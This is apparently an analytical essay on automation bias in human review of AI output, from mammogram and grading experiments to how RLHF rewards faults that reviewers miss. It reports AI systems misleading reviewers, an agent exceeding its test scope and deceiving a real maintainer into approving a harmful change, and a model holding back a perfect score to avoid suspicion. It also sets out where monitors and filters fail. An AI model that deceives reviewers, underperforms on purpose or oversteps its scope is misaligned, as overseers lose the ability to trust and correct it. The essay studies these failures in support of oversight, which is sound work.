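When an AI draws a box on a medical image, the box can cause a clinician to miss a tumour in two ways. It can draw her eyes to one spot, so she stops searching before she reaches a tumour elsewhere. Or she can find the tumour, see no box around it and conclude it is harmless. Only the second mistake is automation bias in the strict sense. Hiding the box until she has searched might prevent the first mistake, but she could still abandon a correct judgment once the box appears.

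### Marks that end a search early

In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) measured how marks affect searching by having 163 people look for a tilted T among Ls in 300 displays, a third of which contained a T. One group saw no marks. In the other two groups, a red circle surrounded one letter in every display with a T and in half of the displays without one. When there was a T, the circle was on it 75% of the time in one group and 25% in the other. The researchers didn't tell either group how reliable the circles were.

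| | Ts found when circled | Ts found when the circle was elsewhere | All Ts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No circles | – | – | 63% |
| Reliable circles | 89% | 42% | 78% |
| Unreliable circles | 84% | 62% | 67% |

Reliable circles helped overall, but people who had them missed more than half of the Ts outside the circle. They also gave up sooner. When a display had no T and the circle surrounded an L, they answered in 3.3 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds for people who never saw circles. Unreliable circles caused neither problem.

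Stopping early was partly sensible. In the group with reliable circles, 125 of the 300 displays had a circle around an L, and only 25 of those (20%) had a T somewhere else. In the group with unreliable circles, 75 of 175 such displays (43%) did. People with reliable circles therefore had less reason to keep looking once they saw that the circled letter was an L. But this meant they searched least thoroughly where the circles had failed, which is where a human searcher is most needed.

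At these rates, reliable circles raise the overall catch rate if they mark more than about 45% of the targets, because 0.45 × 89% + 0.55 × 42% is roughly 63%. This threshold is only approximate because people rely more on marks as the marks get better.

Radiologists also look at less of an image when they have AI support. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI support, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 on the area with the lesion. They were also better at telling cancers from healthy tissue on these images, even though they searched less of the breast.

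Using AI can make mammogram readers more likely to miss cancers that the AI also misses. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 study by Yan Chen's team, in which ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with it. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

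The readers' gaze changed much less than their answers did. On these cancers, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. AuntMinnie reports that each fixation was also about 4% shorter with AI. However, *Automation bias in action* (2026), apparently a conference abstract of the same study, links the shorter fixations to healthy mammograms that the AI system had wrongly marked. Differences this small don't obviously explain a drop of 32 points. Some readers probably saw the cancer but dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it, though averages over a whole image can't show whether anyone looked at the tumour.

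The readers may also have become more reluctant to call women back in general. On healthy mammograms with wrong marks, they gave more correct answers with AI than without it (39% against 21%). One such mammogram had three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to call this woman back without AI, but only two did with the marks. The low scores may have reassured them. The reading without AI always came first, so the order could also explain some of these changes.

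*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* provides clearer evidence that marks affect judgment. In some of its experiments, but not others, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when a mark appeared in the wrong place. They had evidently found the mass, so the mark must have affected what they decided about it.

### Teachers and a wrong score

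To isolate deference, researchers need a task that requires no searching. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, came close to this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a proposed score of 5 out of 10. The proposed score was too harsh in one version, where four answers were right and the fair score was 8, and too lenient in the other, where one answer was right and the fair score was 2. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the score came from a colleague or from an AI system.

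The teachers then gave their own score. Anyone who left the harsh 5 unchanged would be three points away from the fair score. On average, teachers were 1.38 points away when the proposed score supposedly came from a colleague and 1.58 points away when it supposedly came from AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. When the proposed score was too lenient, the average gaps were 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

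The label therefore changed scores by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. Both groups stayed more than a point away from the fair score even though they could see which answers were right, so most of the error was unrelated to AI. The proposed score may have acted as an anchor, a starting value from which people adjust too little, but some teachers may also have thought certain answers deserved more credit than others. A group that graded the same exercise without a proposed score would have helped separate these explanations.

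In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains why only harsh scores would benefit from an AI label: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The data support this only weakly. Teachers rated the AI system as less able than the colleague in both versions, though the difference was smaller when the score was harsh. They also gave these ratings after setting their own score, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

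The effect looked strongest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Some of these differences are too uncertain to use in choosing reviewers, but they give schools no reason to assume that their keenest AI users will be their best checkers.

### Physicians and a failing AI system

A common proposal for reducing deference is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI system's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 2026). Each listened to 40 heart recordings and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system.

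The researchers told the physicians that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In fact, they had set its answers to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as another clue that something was wrong. Half of the physicians saw the system's answer before they listened. The other half listened and gave their own answer, then saw the system's answer and could change theirs.

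The physicians' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, when the AI system worked well, they scored lower than it did. In the last block, the system was wrong on every case, so the physicians overruled many of its mistakes. But those who judged cases before seeing the system's answers would have done better in the last three blocks if they had kept their first answers. Those first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so tiredness probably didn't cause the decline.

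Few of them noticed that the system had become less reliable. After the experiment, six of the 48 mentioned it. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 reported a decline. Average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, physicians who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen the AI system's answer first. The effect of judging first differed significantly between blocks, but the gap in the last block is uncertain on its own. A rough calculation from the published spread of scores gives a 95% confidence interval from 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that judging first reduces accuracy.

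### What a disagreement reveals

Physicians who believed the advertised accuracy had good reason to give up their own answers when the AI system disagreed. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time, the system is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, either the system is right and she is wrong (0.96 × 0.25 = 0.24), or she is right and the system is wrong (0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03). The system is then eight times as likely as she is to be right. If the system's accuracy has dropped to 50%, she is three times as likely as the system to be right, but judging the case first doesn't tell her that its accuracy has dropped.

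The number of disagreements does contain that information. The table extends the example to the accuracy levels in the trial.

| Accuracy of the AI system | Expected disagreements in 10 recordings | Chance that she is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as advertised) | 2.7 | 11% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 25% |
| 60% | 4.5 | 67% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 75% |
| 0% | 7.5 | 100% |

One physician could put an extra disagreement or two down to chance. A hospital that pooled its physicians' first answers would notice a rise in disagreements much sooner. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers monitor AI systems across many cases, because they are better placed to see a malfunction than someone treating patients under time pressure. Judging first could therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve individual decisions, provided the software records the first answers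 and someone compares them with the AI system's.

The physicians in the trial seem to have blamed themselves. Their confidence in their first answers fell before their trust in the AI system did, even though their accuracy hadn't dropped. Repeated disagreement may have lowered the confidence of those who judged first, which could explain why they did poorly in the last block. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively offer a similar interpretation.

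### When judging first has helped

Earlier experiments were more encouraging. Schlicker and colleagues cite 2021 work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who found that making people think before accepting an AI's answer can reduce overreliance. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, reports a benefit in a task much like breast screening.

Kunar taught 20 people with no medical training to recognise cancers on mammograms. They searched 1,000 images with computer marks shown from the start, and 1,000 in which the marks appeared only after they had given a first answer. One image in ten contained a cancer. In the images with a cancer, the simulated marks were on the cancer in 60%, in the wrong place in 20% and absent in 20%. People missed 29% of the cancers when the marks were there from the start and 21% when they judged first, with no significant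 difference in false alarms.

Nearly all the clear benefit came from images with a mark in the wrong place. When the mark was on the cancer, people who judged first did worse, missing 11% instead of 6%. They spent only about half a second on the second look, and Kunar suspects some dismissed a correct mark because it contradicted their first answer.

Several differences could explain why this result differs from that of the heart-sound trial. A mark can draw a viewer's attention away from the rest of a mammogram, so delaying it lets the viewer search without that distraction. Listeners can replay a heart recording in full, so they have little searching to do, and the word "abnormal" mainly affects their decision. Kunar also warned participants that the marks could be wrong or missing, while Schlicker and colleagues advertised 96% accuracy.

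The warning may matter more. The AI system was wrong about every heart sound in the last block, so physicians would have done better there by keeping their first answers. Apparently they didn't do this often enough, perhaps because of what they had heard about the system. An experiment could settle this by varying the advertised accuracy and the type of task separately.

The effect of judging first also depends on how accurate the marks are. In Kunar's study, they were wrong or missing for 40% of the cancers. Better software would mark more cancers correctly, so the loss on those cancers would matter more, and judging first could lead to more misses overall.

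The effect of wrong advice can vary widely, as two other studies show. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays before they saw AI feedback. Wrong feedback then lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, or 9.6 points among students, and correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points. The smaller losses are consistent with a benefit from judging first, but the tasks were too different to compare closely.

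Reviewers can also defer too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and on average did no better with them. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, but two readings of the same image may share mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI system flagged every severe case of a heart valve disease, but the five cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly. A protocol that encourages reviewers to trust themselves would make the problem of too little deference worse.

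### Decades of computer marks on mammograms

Breast screening is an example of judging first outside the laboratory. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices in the United States, requires radiologists to interpret a mammogram before they look at the computer's marks. According to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, the share of digital screening mammograms in the United States read with such marks rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012.

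*Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes an early study by Freer and Ulissey in which the radiologist found 41 of 49 cancers and the computer marked 40. The computer's marks included the eight cancers that the radiologist had missed, which raised the number found by 19.5%. However, the share of women called back for further tests rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, and radiologists dismissed 97.4% of the marks, or about 37 for each one they accepted.

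Larger studies didn't confirm the benefit. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* cites 2015 research on 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients that found no improvement from computer marks. Having to reject almost every mark may have taught radiologists to reject the useful ones too. Expecting marks can also weaken the first search. Kunar cites an eye-tracking experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of an image when they knew marks would follow than when they searched without any.

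Making the marks optional probably wouldn't solve this. In another of Kunar's experiments, people who could choose to see the marks after judging a mammogram looked at them only 34% of the time. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks were always shown from the start, but they raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%).

The old software is a poor guide to current AI systems, which produce better marks. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the share of radiologist-detected cancers given the highest risk score rose from 87.1% to 93.5% even between two recent versions of one product. But both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers, which are found between two screenings.

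### Independent readers

Many screening programmes have two radiologists interpret each mammogram independently, so that the first opinion doesn't influence the second. A consensus conference or a third person may settle disagreements. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* puts the rise in the catch rate from this double reading at 5 to 15%. Double reading still misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites catch rates of 70 to 72% in the German programme between 2011 and 2016.

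Readers who work independently can't explain to each other what they see. Kunar describes earlier experiments in which two people searched for rare cancers. Pairs in the same room became better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, while pairs who worked separately found more cancers because their combined answer was less cautious than a single person's. Reading separately and then discussing disagreements, as a consensus conference allows, could provide some of both benefits but would take more staff time.

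An AI system can also serve as an independent reader. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI system's result. A high enough AI risk score sent the case to the consensus conference even when no radiologist had flagged it. The result therefore couldn't change where the radiologists looked or make them doubt their first judgment, though the conference could still defer to it or dismiss it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0 to 9%).

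Other studies let radiologists see the AI system's output. The table shows how many cancers they found per 1,000 screenings.

| Study | Reading with AI | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI (Sweden, randomised) | One or two readers, depending on the AI score | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| AI-STREAM (South Korea) | One reader with AI marks | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| PRAIM (Germany, not randomised) | AI support in routine screening | 6.7 | 5.7 |

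The strongest evidence comes from the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and, according to Lund University, marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. About 90% of the mammograms needed only one reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and the number of readings fell by 44%.

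The trial also counted interval cancers, those that came to light before the next screening, because a higher detection rate doesn't by itself prove that fewer cancers were missed. HealthDay (2026) gives 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. With about 53,000 women in each group, radiologists found roughly 75 more cancers with AI support, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have caused symptoms before the next screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most were small and invasive but had not reached the lymph nodes, and argues that finding them early was a real benefit.

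These results don't contradict the experiments with wrong marks. MASAI compared whole protocols, so it can't show whether low AI scores led radiologists to overlook cancers they would otherwise have found. If they did, the AI system's benefits elsewhere seem to have made up for it. The balance could be worse with a weaker system, or one that performs poorly on a hospital's own patients.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

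Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article names as automation bias. The article sets no minimum catch rate, and providers can add an on-screen warning much more easily than they can show that reviewers are able to detect a malfunction.

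Warnings may help somewhat. Moher and colleagues describe an experiment by Kunar and Watson in which people told to ignore computer marks made fewer mistakes when the marks were wrong, though the marks still influenced them. But someone who ignores every mark also loses the benefit of the correct ones.

These duties do not apply yet. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as grading students, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as many medical devices.

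Article 14 requires a second human check only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the check disproportionate. Separate confirmation keeps the second person from deferring to the first, but both know that the AI system has reported a match. An agency could give them the independence that radiologists had in ScreenTrustCAD by mixing the reported match with photographs of similar-looking people and asking each checker to pick out the person, if anyone, who matches.

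## How an AI system can gain from what reviewers miss

An AI system gains when a reviewer accepts a faulty output as sound, even if the system has no goal of getting faults past review. A company that hears about few faults will probably trust its system more, give it more work and check it less.

Suppose an AI system drafts letters for an insurer, and some of them give customers the wrong deadline for an appeal. These letters may pass by accident, because the reviewers were looking at the wording and nobody complained. The errors may also come from training. If reviewers used to reject clumsy letters and approve smooth ones with wrong dates, a model trained on their decisions will learn to write smoothly but not to get dates right. Or the system may infer what its reviewers check and deliberately use that to get a faulty letter approved.

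### Faults that survive by accident

Suppose reviewers check 100 faulty letters. Fifty have an obvious fault, such as a missing page, and reviewers catch 90% of those. The other 50 have a subtle fault, such as a plausible but wrong deadline, and reviewers catch only 30%. Reviewers therefore pass 40 faulty letters, 5 with obvious faults and 35 with subtle ones. The system made both kinds of fault equally often, but customers receive seven times as many subtle faults as obvious ones. If staff reuse approved letters as templates, the subtle faults accumulate, as errors did when models edited the same document many times.

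Fluent writing can make faults harder to notice, even when no one intends it to. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who trusted well-structured answers, skimmed them and filled in the gaps themselves, much as readers in the eye-tracking experiments mentally corrected a repeated "the".

Chance can also affect how often a model admits its mistakes. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model 20 times to solve arithmetic puzzles, rewarding it only for correct solutions. The 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. If a model failed on 60 puzzles out of 100, it would leave 44 wrong answers unadmitted at the lowest rate and 6 at the highest. A reviewer who relies on admissions would therefore miss far more errors with some versions than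 with others, even though the versions have similar test scores.

On balance, training hardly reduced how often these models admitted failure. Ten versions admitted more failures than the model they started from, and ten admitted fewer. In another experiment, tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic changed how often a model admitted failure. The main model was very small by current standards, but admissions also varied widely in a model about 20 times as large.

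### Training on approval

When a model is rewarded for approval, problems that reviewers miss no longer get through only by chance, because training steadily favors whatever reviewers approve. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Training then makes the first model more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

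At the catch rates above, reviewers approve 10% of letters with an obvious fault and 70% of letters with a quiet one. Training on approval therefore rewards quiet faults seven times as often as obvious ones, even if the model has no aim to deceive. The table shows what happens if training changes the mix of faults but not their number.

| | Obvious faults | Quiet faults | Caught | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
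| Before training | 50 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| After training | 10 | 90 | 36 | 64 |

Reported faults fall by 40%, but faults that reach customers rise by 60%. A manager who sees only the reports would conclude the system had improved.

But reviewers approve sound letters more often than either kind of faulty letter, so training should also make the model more accurate if it can learn to be. Suppose the 100 faulty letters came from a batch of 1,000, reviewers approved all 900 sound ones, and the company trains a new model to imitate the 940 approved letters. If the new model makes each kind of fault exactly as often as it appears in those letters, its next 1,000 letters will contain about 43 faults, 37 of them quiet. Reviewers will catch about 16 and pass 27. Customers are better off, but the faults that reach them have fallen by only a third, from 40 to 27. The faults reviewers report have fallen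 by nearly three-quarters, from 60 to 16, so the company will overestimate the improvement.

Whether harm rises or falls therefore depends on how much of the training makes the system's work correct rather than just making it look correct. With the mix in the table's second row, customers are better off only if the total number of faults falls below about 62. Approvals given without much attention, such as those behind the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's individual prompts, would be a particularly poor signal to train on, because they barely distinguish sound work from work with either kind of fault.

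### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real reviewers. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and had people judge answers the model gave before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which.

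For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors. Each had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Reviewers earned more for correct decisions. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

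| Task | Source of the training reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | General preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two easiest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, though the answers were barely more accurate. In the first reading condition, reviewers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Reviewers worked at least as hard as before, and those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

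These weren't all failures of attention. The average passage ran to about 3,700 words, far more than most people can read carefully in three minutes, so many reviewers must have judged the argument without finding the relevant lines. The result still fits the worked example, because the faults that remained after training were harder for people to catch in the time they had. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of the imperfect rewards. Those models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often.

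*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on the size of the effect. They examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short during training that the model could not have worked out the right answer to about 87% of the questions. The reward model never saw the passages. The model therefore had no way to learn to be right, and could raise its score only by arguing more persuasively.

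The critics then reran the version of the reading task that used general preferences. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they restored the cuts to the passage but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward still didn't rise at its expense. The cuts therefore can't fully explain the original result, and the choice of model or the other changes must have mattered too.

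Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part with human reviewers, and they reran only one of the three conditions. In the programming task they found milder flaws, including that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from users' reactions. But they doubt that Wen's experiment shows how strong the incentive is when a company pays people to judge outputs.

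The two studies suggest that training on approval is most dangerous where the model can't find the right answer, or where the reward doesn't distinguish it from wrong ones. The percentages in the table are best read as what can happen under poor conditions. Current models succeed at far more tasks than 2024 models did, but developers presumably also train them on harder tasks.

### Errors in the ratings

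*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) examined the judgments that go into this kind of training. Fifty people chose the better response from pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected response as if they had chosen it. People failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and many praised the response they had just rejected.

This is close to change blindness, since the original pair was no longer on the screen. It suggests that many ratings rest on slight preferences, and that asking raters to justify their choices is a weak check on whether they looked carefully. It doesn't prove that the ratings were wrong, because a real rating system would have stored the first choice.

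Wu also trained reward models on ratings with some of the choices reversed. Reversing a random 10% lowered the usual measure of accuracy by only 0.9 points, too little for most companies to notice. Reversing the closest 30% of comparisons did much more damage than reversing the clearest 30%. Faults that are hard to notice presumably produce close comparisons, so raters' errors may be concentrated where they distort training most.

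A consistent bias does more harm than random mistakes, which tend to cancel out. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a bias in people's preferences shifts the model's behaviour towards agreeing with the user. One remedy is to judge an output after its consequences are known, such as a customer missing a deadline. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating this hindsight during training.

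### Tests and AI graders

One objection is that human approval now matters much less. When a model learns to write code or solve math problems, a program can often check the result, and AI graders can score much of its other work. Neither gets tired or runs out of time. If a test checks every deadline against the policy, a model gains nothing from a wrong deadline that people would overlook.

Wen's comparison with true correctness supports this objection, since better rewards made the models both more accurate and less misleading. But the programming task also used automatic tests as its reward. The researchers chose two easy tests for each problem because reviewers in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The trained model then did better on tests that people wrote later, including when its program was wrong. Tests remove the incentive only for the faults they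 cover, and they don't cover silent defects.

AI graders cover more kinds of fault, but they tend to fail on the same items. In *Tampered ML* (2026), AI judges compared pairs of machine learning experiments and had to pick the sounder design. One experiment in each pair contained a planted flaw. The three strongest judges came from different companies, yet all three failed on 290 of the 1,858 pairs.

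From the published counts, the three judges failed on 31% of pairs on average. If their failures had been unrelated, all three would have failed together on at most about 53 pairs, but they did so on 290. People with graduate training in the field reviewed 79 of these and confirmed the planted flaw in only 52, so some of the 290 were bad questions. Setting aside a third of them still leaves about 190, more than three times the expected number. Adding more AI graders would therefore help less than their individual scores suggest.

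This is evidence only that graders share blind spots with one another. The evidence on whether they also share them with people is mixed. The testers in Anthropic's experiment tended to miss the same dangerous commands as the classifier, but OpenAI's critics found many errors that people had overlooked. The overlap is probably largest for graders trained on human ratings, because those ratings reflect what the raters missed.

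AI graders also have weaknesses. Wu told 15 AI judges that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false claim 4% to 33% of the time. Having models argue against each other may make graders harder to exploit, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports for training with AI feedback.

### Acting on beliefs about the grader

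A model can gain in the ways described so far without representing who judges it. It does so on purpose only if it represents the people or programs that check its work and uses that representation to guide its behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from partway through training, before any safety training.

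Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With a version of o3 from late in training, the copy taught that the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

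The gap between the two copies is good evidence that beliefs about the grader influenced the late version, because a fixed habit would have produced the same behaviour in both. The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, which suggests that training strengthened that influence. The training route can therefore lead to the deliberate one. However, the grader in these documents was an automatic process, and the choice was between honesty and finishing a task. The experiment didn't test whether a model would place its faults where a person was unlikely to look.

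A model's written reasoning offers more direct clues, but they are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that reasoning about grading and oversight became more common during o3's training. It was rare in ordinary use, where the researchers confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. Such reasoning does no harm by itself, and a model that engages in it may still behave well.

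The absence of written reasoning about oversight isn't reassuring. In one test that gave a model an incentive to falsify records, such reasoning fell from 55% of cases late in training to 3% in the released version, and misconduct fell from 95% to under 1%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model acquired better motives or merely stopped writing the reasoning down.

### An agent and a real maintainer

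In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed a harmful change to a real public software project and tried to deceive the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and avoiding it depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

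The agent took these steps to complete its assigned task, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards that normally apply. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Other models may behave similarly, since AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

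One possible excuse was that the agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by restarting the model in a simulation from an edited summary of its earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the test. Mythos 5 still went ahead in every run, although when asked separately it usually said that doing so would harm a real person. When also told not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

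A false belief about the maintainer therefore doesn't seem to explain the behaviour, though the model's reasoning often included poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. The agent clearly acted to win a reviewer's approval for something harmful. But Järviniemi and colleagues didn't vary how carefully the maintainer would review the change, so we can't tell from their replays whether the agent took the limits of human attention into account.

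### Evidence that would separate the three routes

The remedy depends on how a fault got past reviewers. More careful review can catch faults that survive by accident. If training is responsible, the model will keep producing hard-to-notice faults until its developer changes the reward. An agent that uses information about its reviewers may adapt to any check it can predict.

Review records can't show whether training on approval has made a system's faults harder to notice, because reported faults also fall when the system improves. To find out, a company would need experts to check a sample of outputs from several versions of the model, without a time limit and before ordinary review. If training on approval is the cause, the share of hard-to-notice faults should rise during that training in most repeat runs, and should rise less in a copy trained on true correctness. If the cause is accidental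 variation, the pattern should look more like Feng and colleagues' result, in which some runs were better than the starting model and others were worse.

To test for deliberate exploitation, researchers have to change only what the model believes about its reviewers, as Højmark and colleagues did with graders. For the insurance letters, they could teach one copy of the model that reviewers check every date and another that reviewers check every amount. If wrong amounts then became common in the first copy's letters and wrong dates in the second's, beliefs about the reviewers would have to be part of the cause. But the model might only be taking more care where it expected a check, so researchers would also need evidence that it knew about the faults it left in. It might also recognise the test and behave unusually well.

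Researchers can also look inside the model, though this has worked poorly so far. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It recognised bad code almost perfectly when the code came from a model that researchers had deliberately built to produce it, but it did no better than chance on the models from Wen and colleagues' own experiment. Perhaps those models had no intent for the detector to find, or the detector had learned to recognise something other than intent.

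No published study appears to show a model specifically targeting the limits of human attention. The nearest case comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which Højmark and colleagues cite. A model that had obtained the correct answers without permission chose not to submit a perfect result because it "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was evidently anticipating a reviewer who would examine the result and draw conclusions from it, rather than one who would fail to notice.

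## Review protocols compared on one queue

Suppose a company's AI agents take 10,000 actions in a week, such as running commands and sending messages, and 20 of those actions are harmful. The number of harmful actions the company stops depends on its review protocol, so we can compare several protocols on this one queue.

Two of the figures come from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automatic filter caught 89%. The queue size, the number of harmful actions and the filter's 2% false-alarm rate are assumptions. The comparison also assumes that the measured rates apply to this queue, although the experiment's commands were clearly dangerous and each tester saw only one.

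### One person reads everything

A reviewer who reads all 10,000 actions catches an average of 2.7 of the 20 harmful ones (20 × 0.136) and lets about 17 through. She catches none in roughly one week out of 20. Reading them all takes 28 hours at ten seconds per action.

Even this may be optimistic. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked only about 5% of the dangerous commands, and a person reviewing 10,000 actions reads nearly all of them after her first 50. At 5%, she would catch one of the 20.

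### A filter chooses what people read

In a queue of 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, a filter that catches 89% of harmful actions flags about 18 and misses about two. If it also flags 2% of the 9,980 harmless actions, that adds about 200. People then read about 220 actions instead of 10,000, and about 8% of the actions they read are harmful instead of 0.2%.

The assumed 2% could be far off, so the table also uses the rates from Anthropic's earlier test of its two-stage filter on real actions.

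| Filter | Actions people read | Share of those that are harmful | Harmful actions left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example (catches 89%, flags 2% of harmless actions) | 217 | 8% | 2.2 |
| Anthropic's quick first stage (93.4% and 8.5%) | 867 | 2% | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's two stages together (83% and 0.4%) | 57 | 29% | 3.4 |

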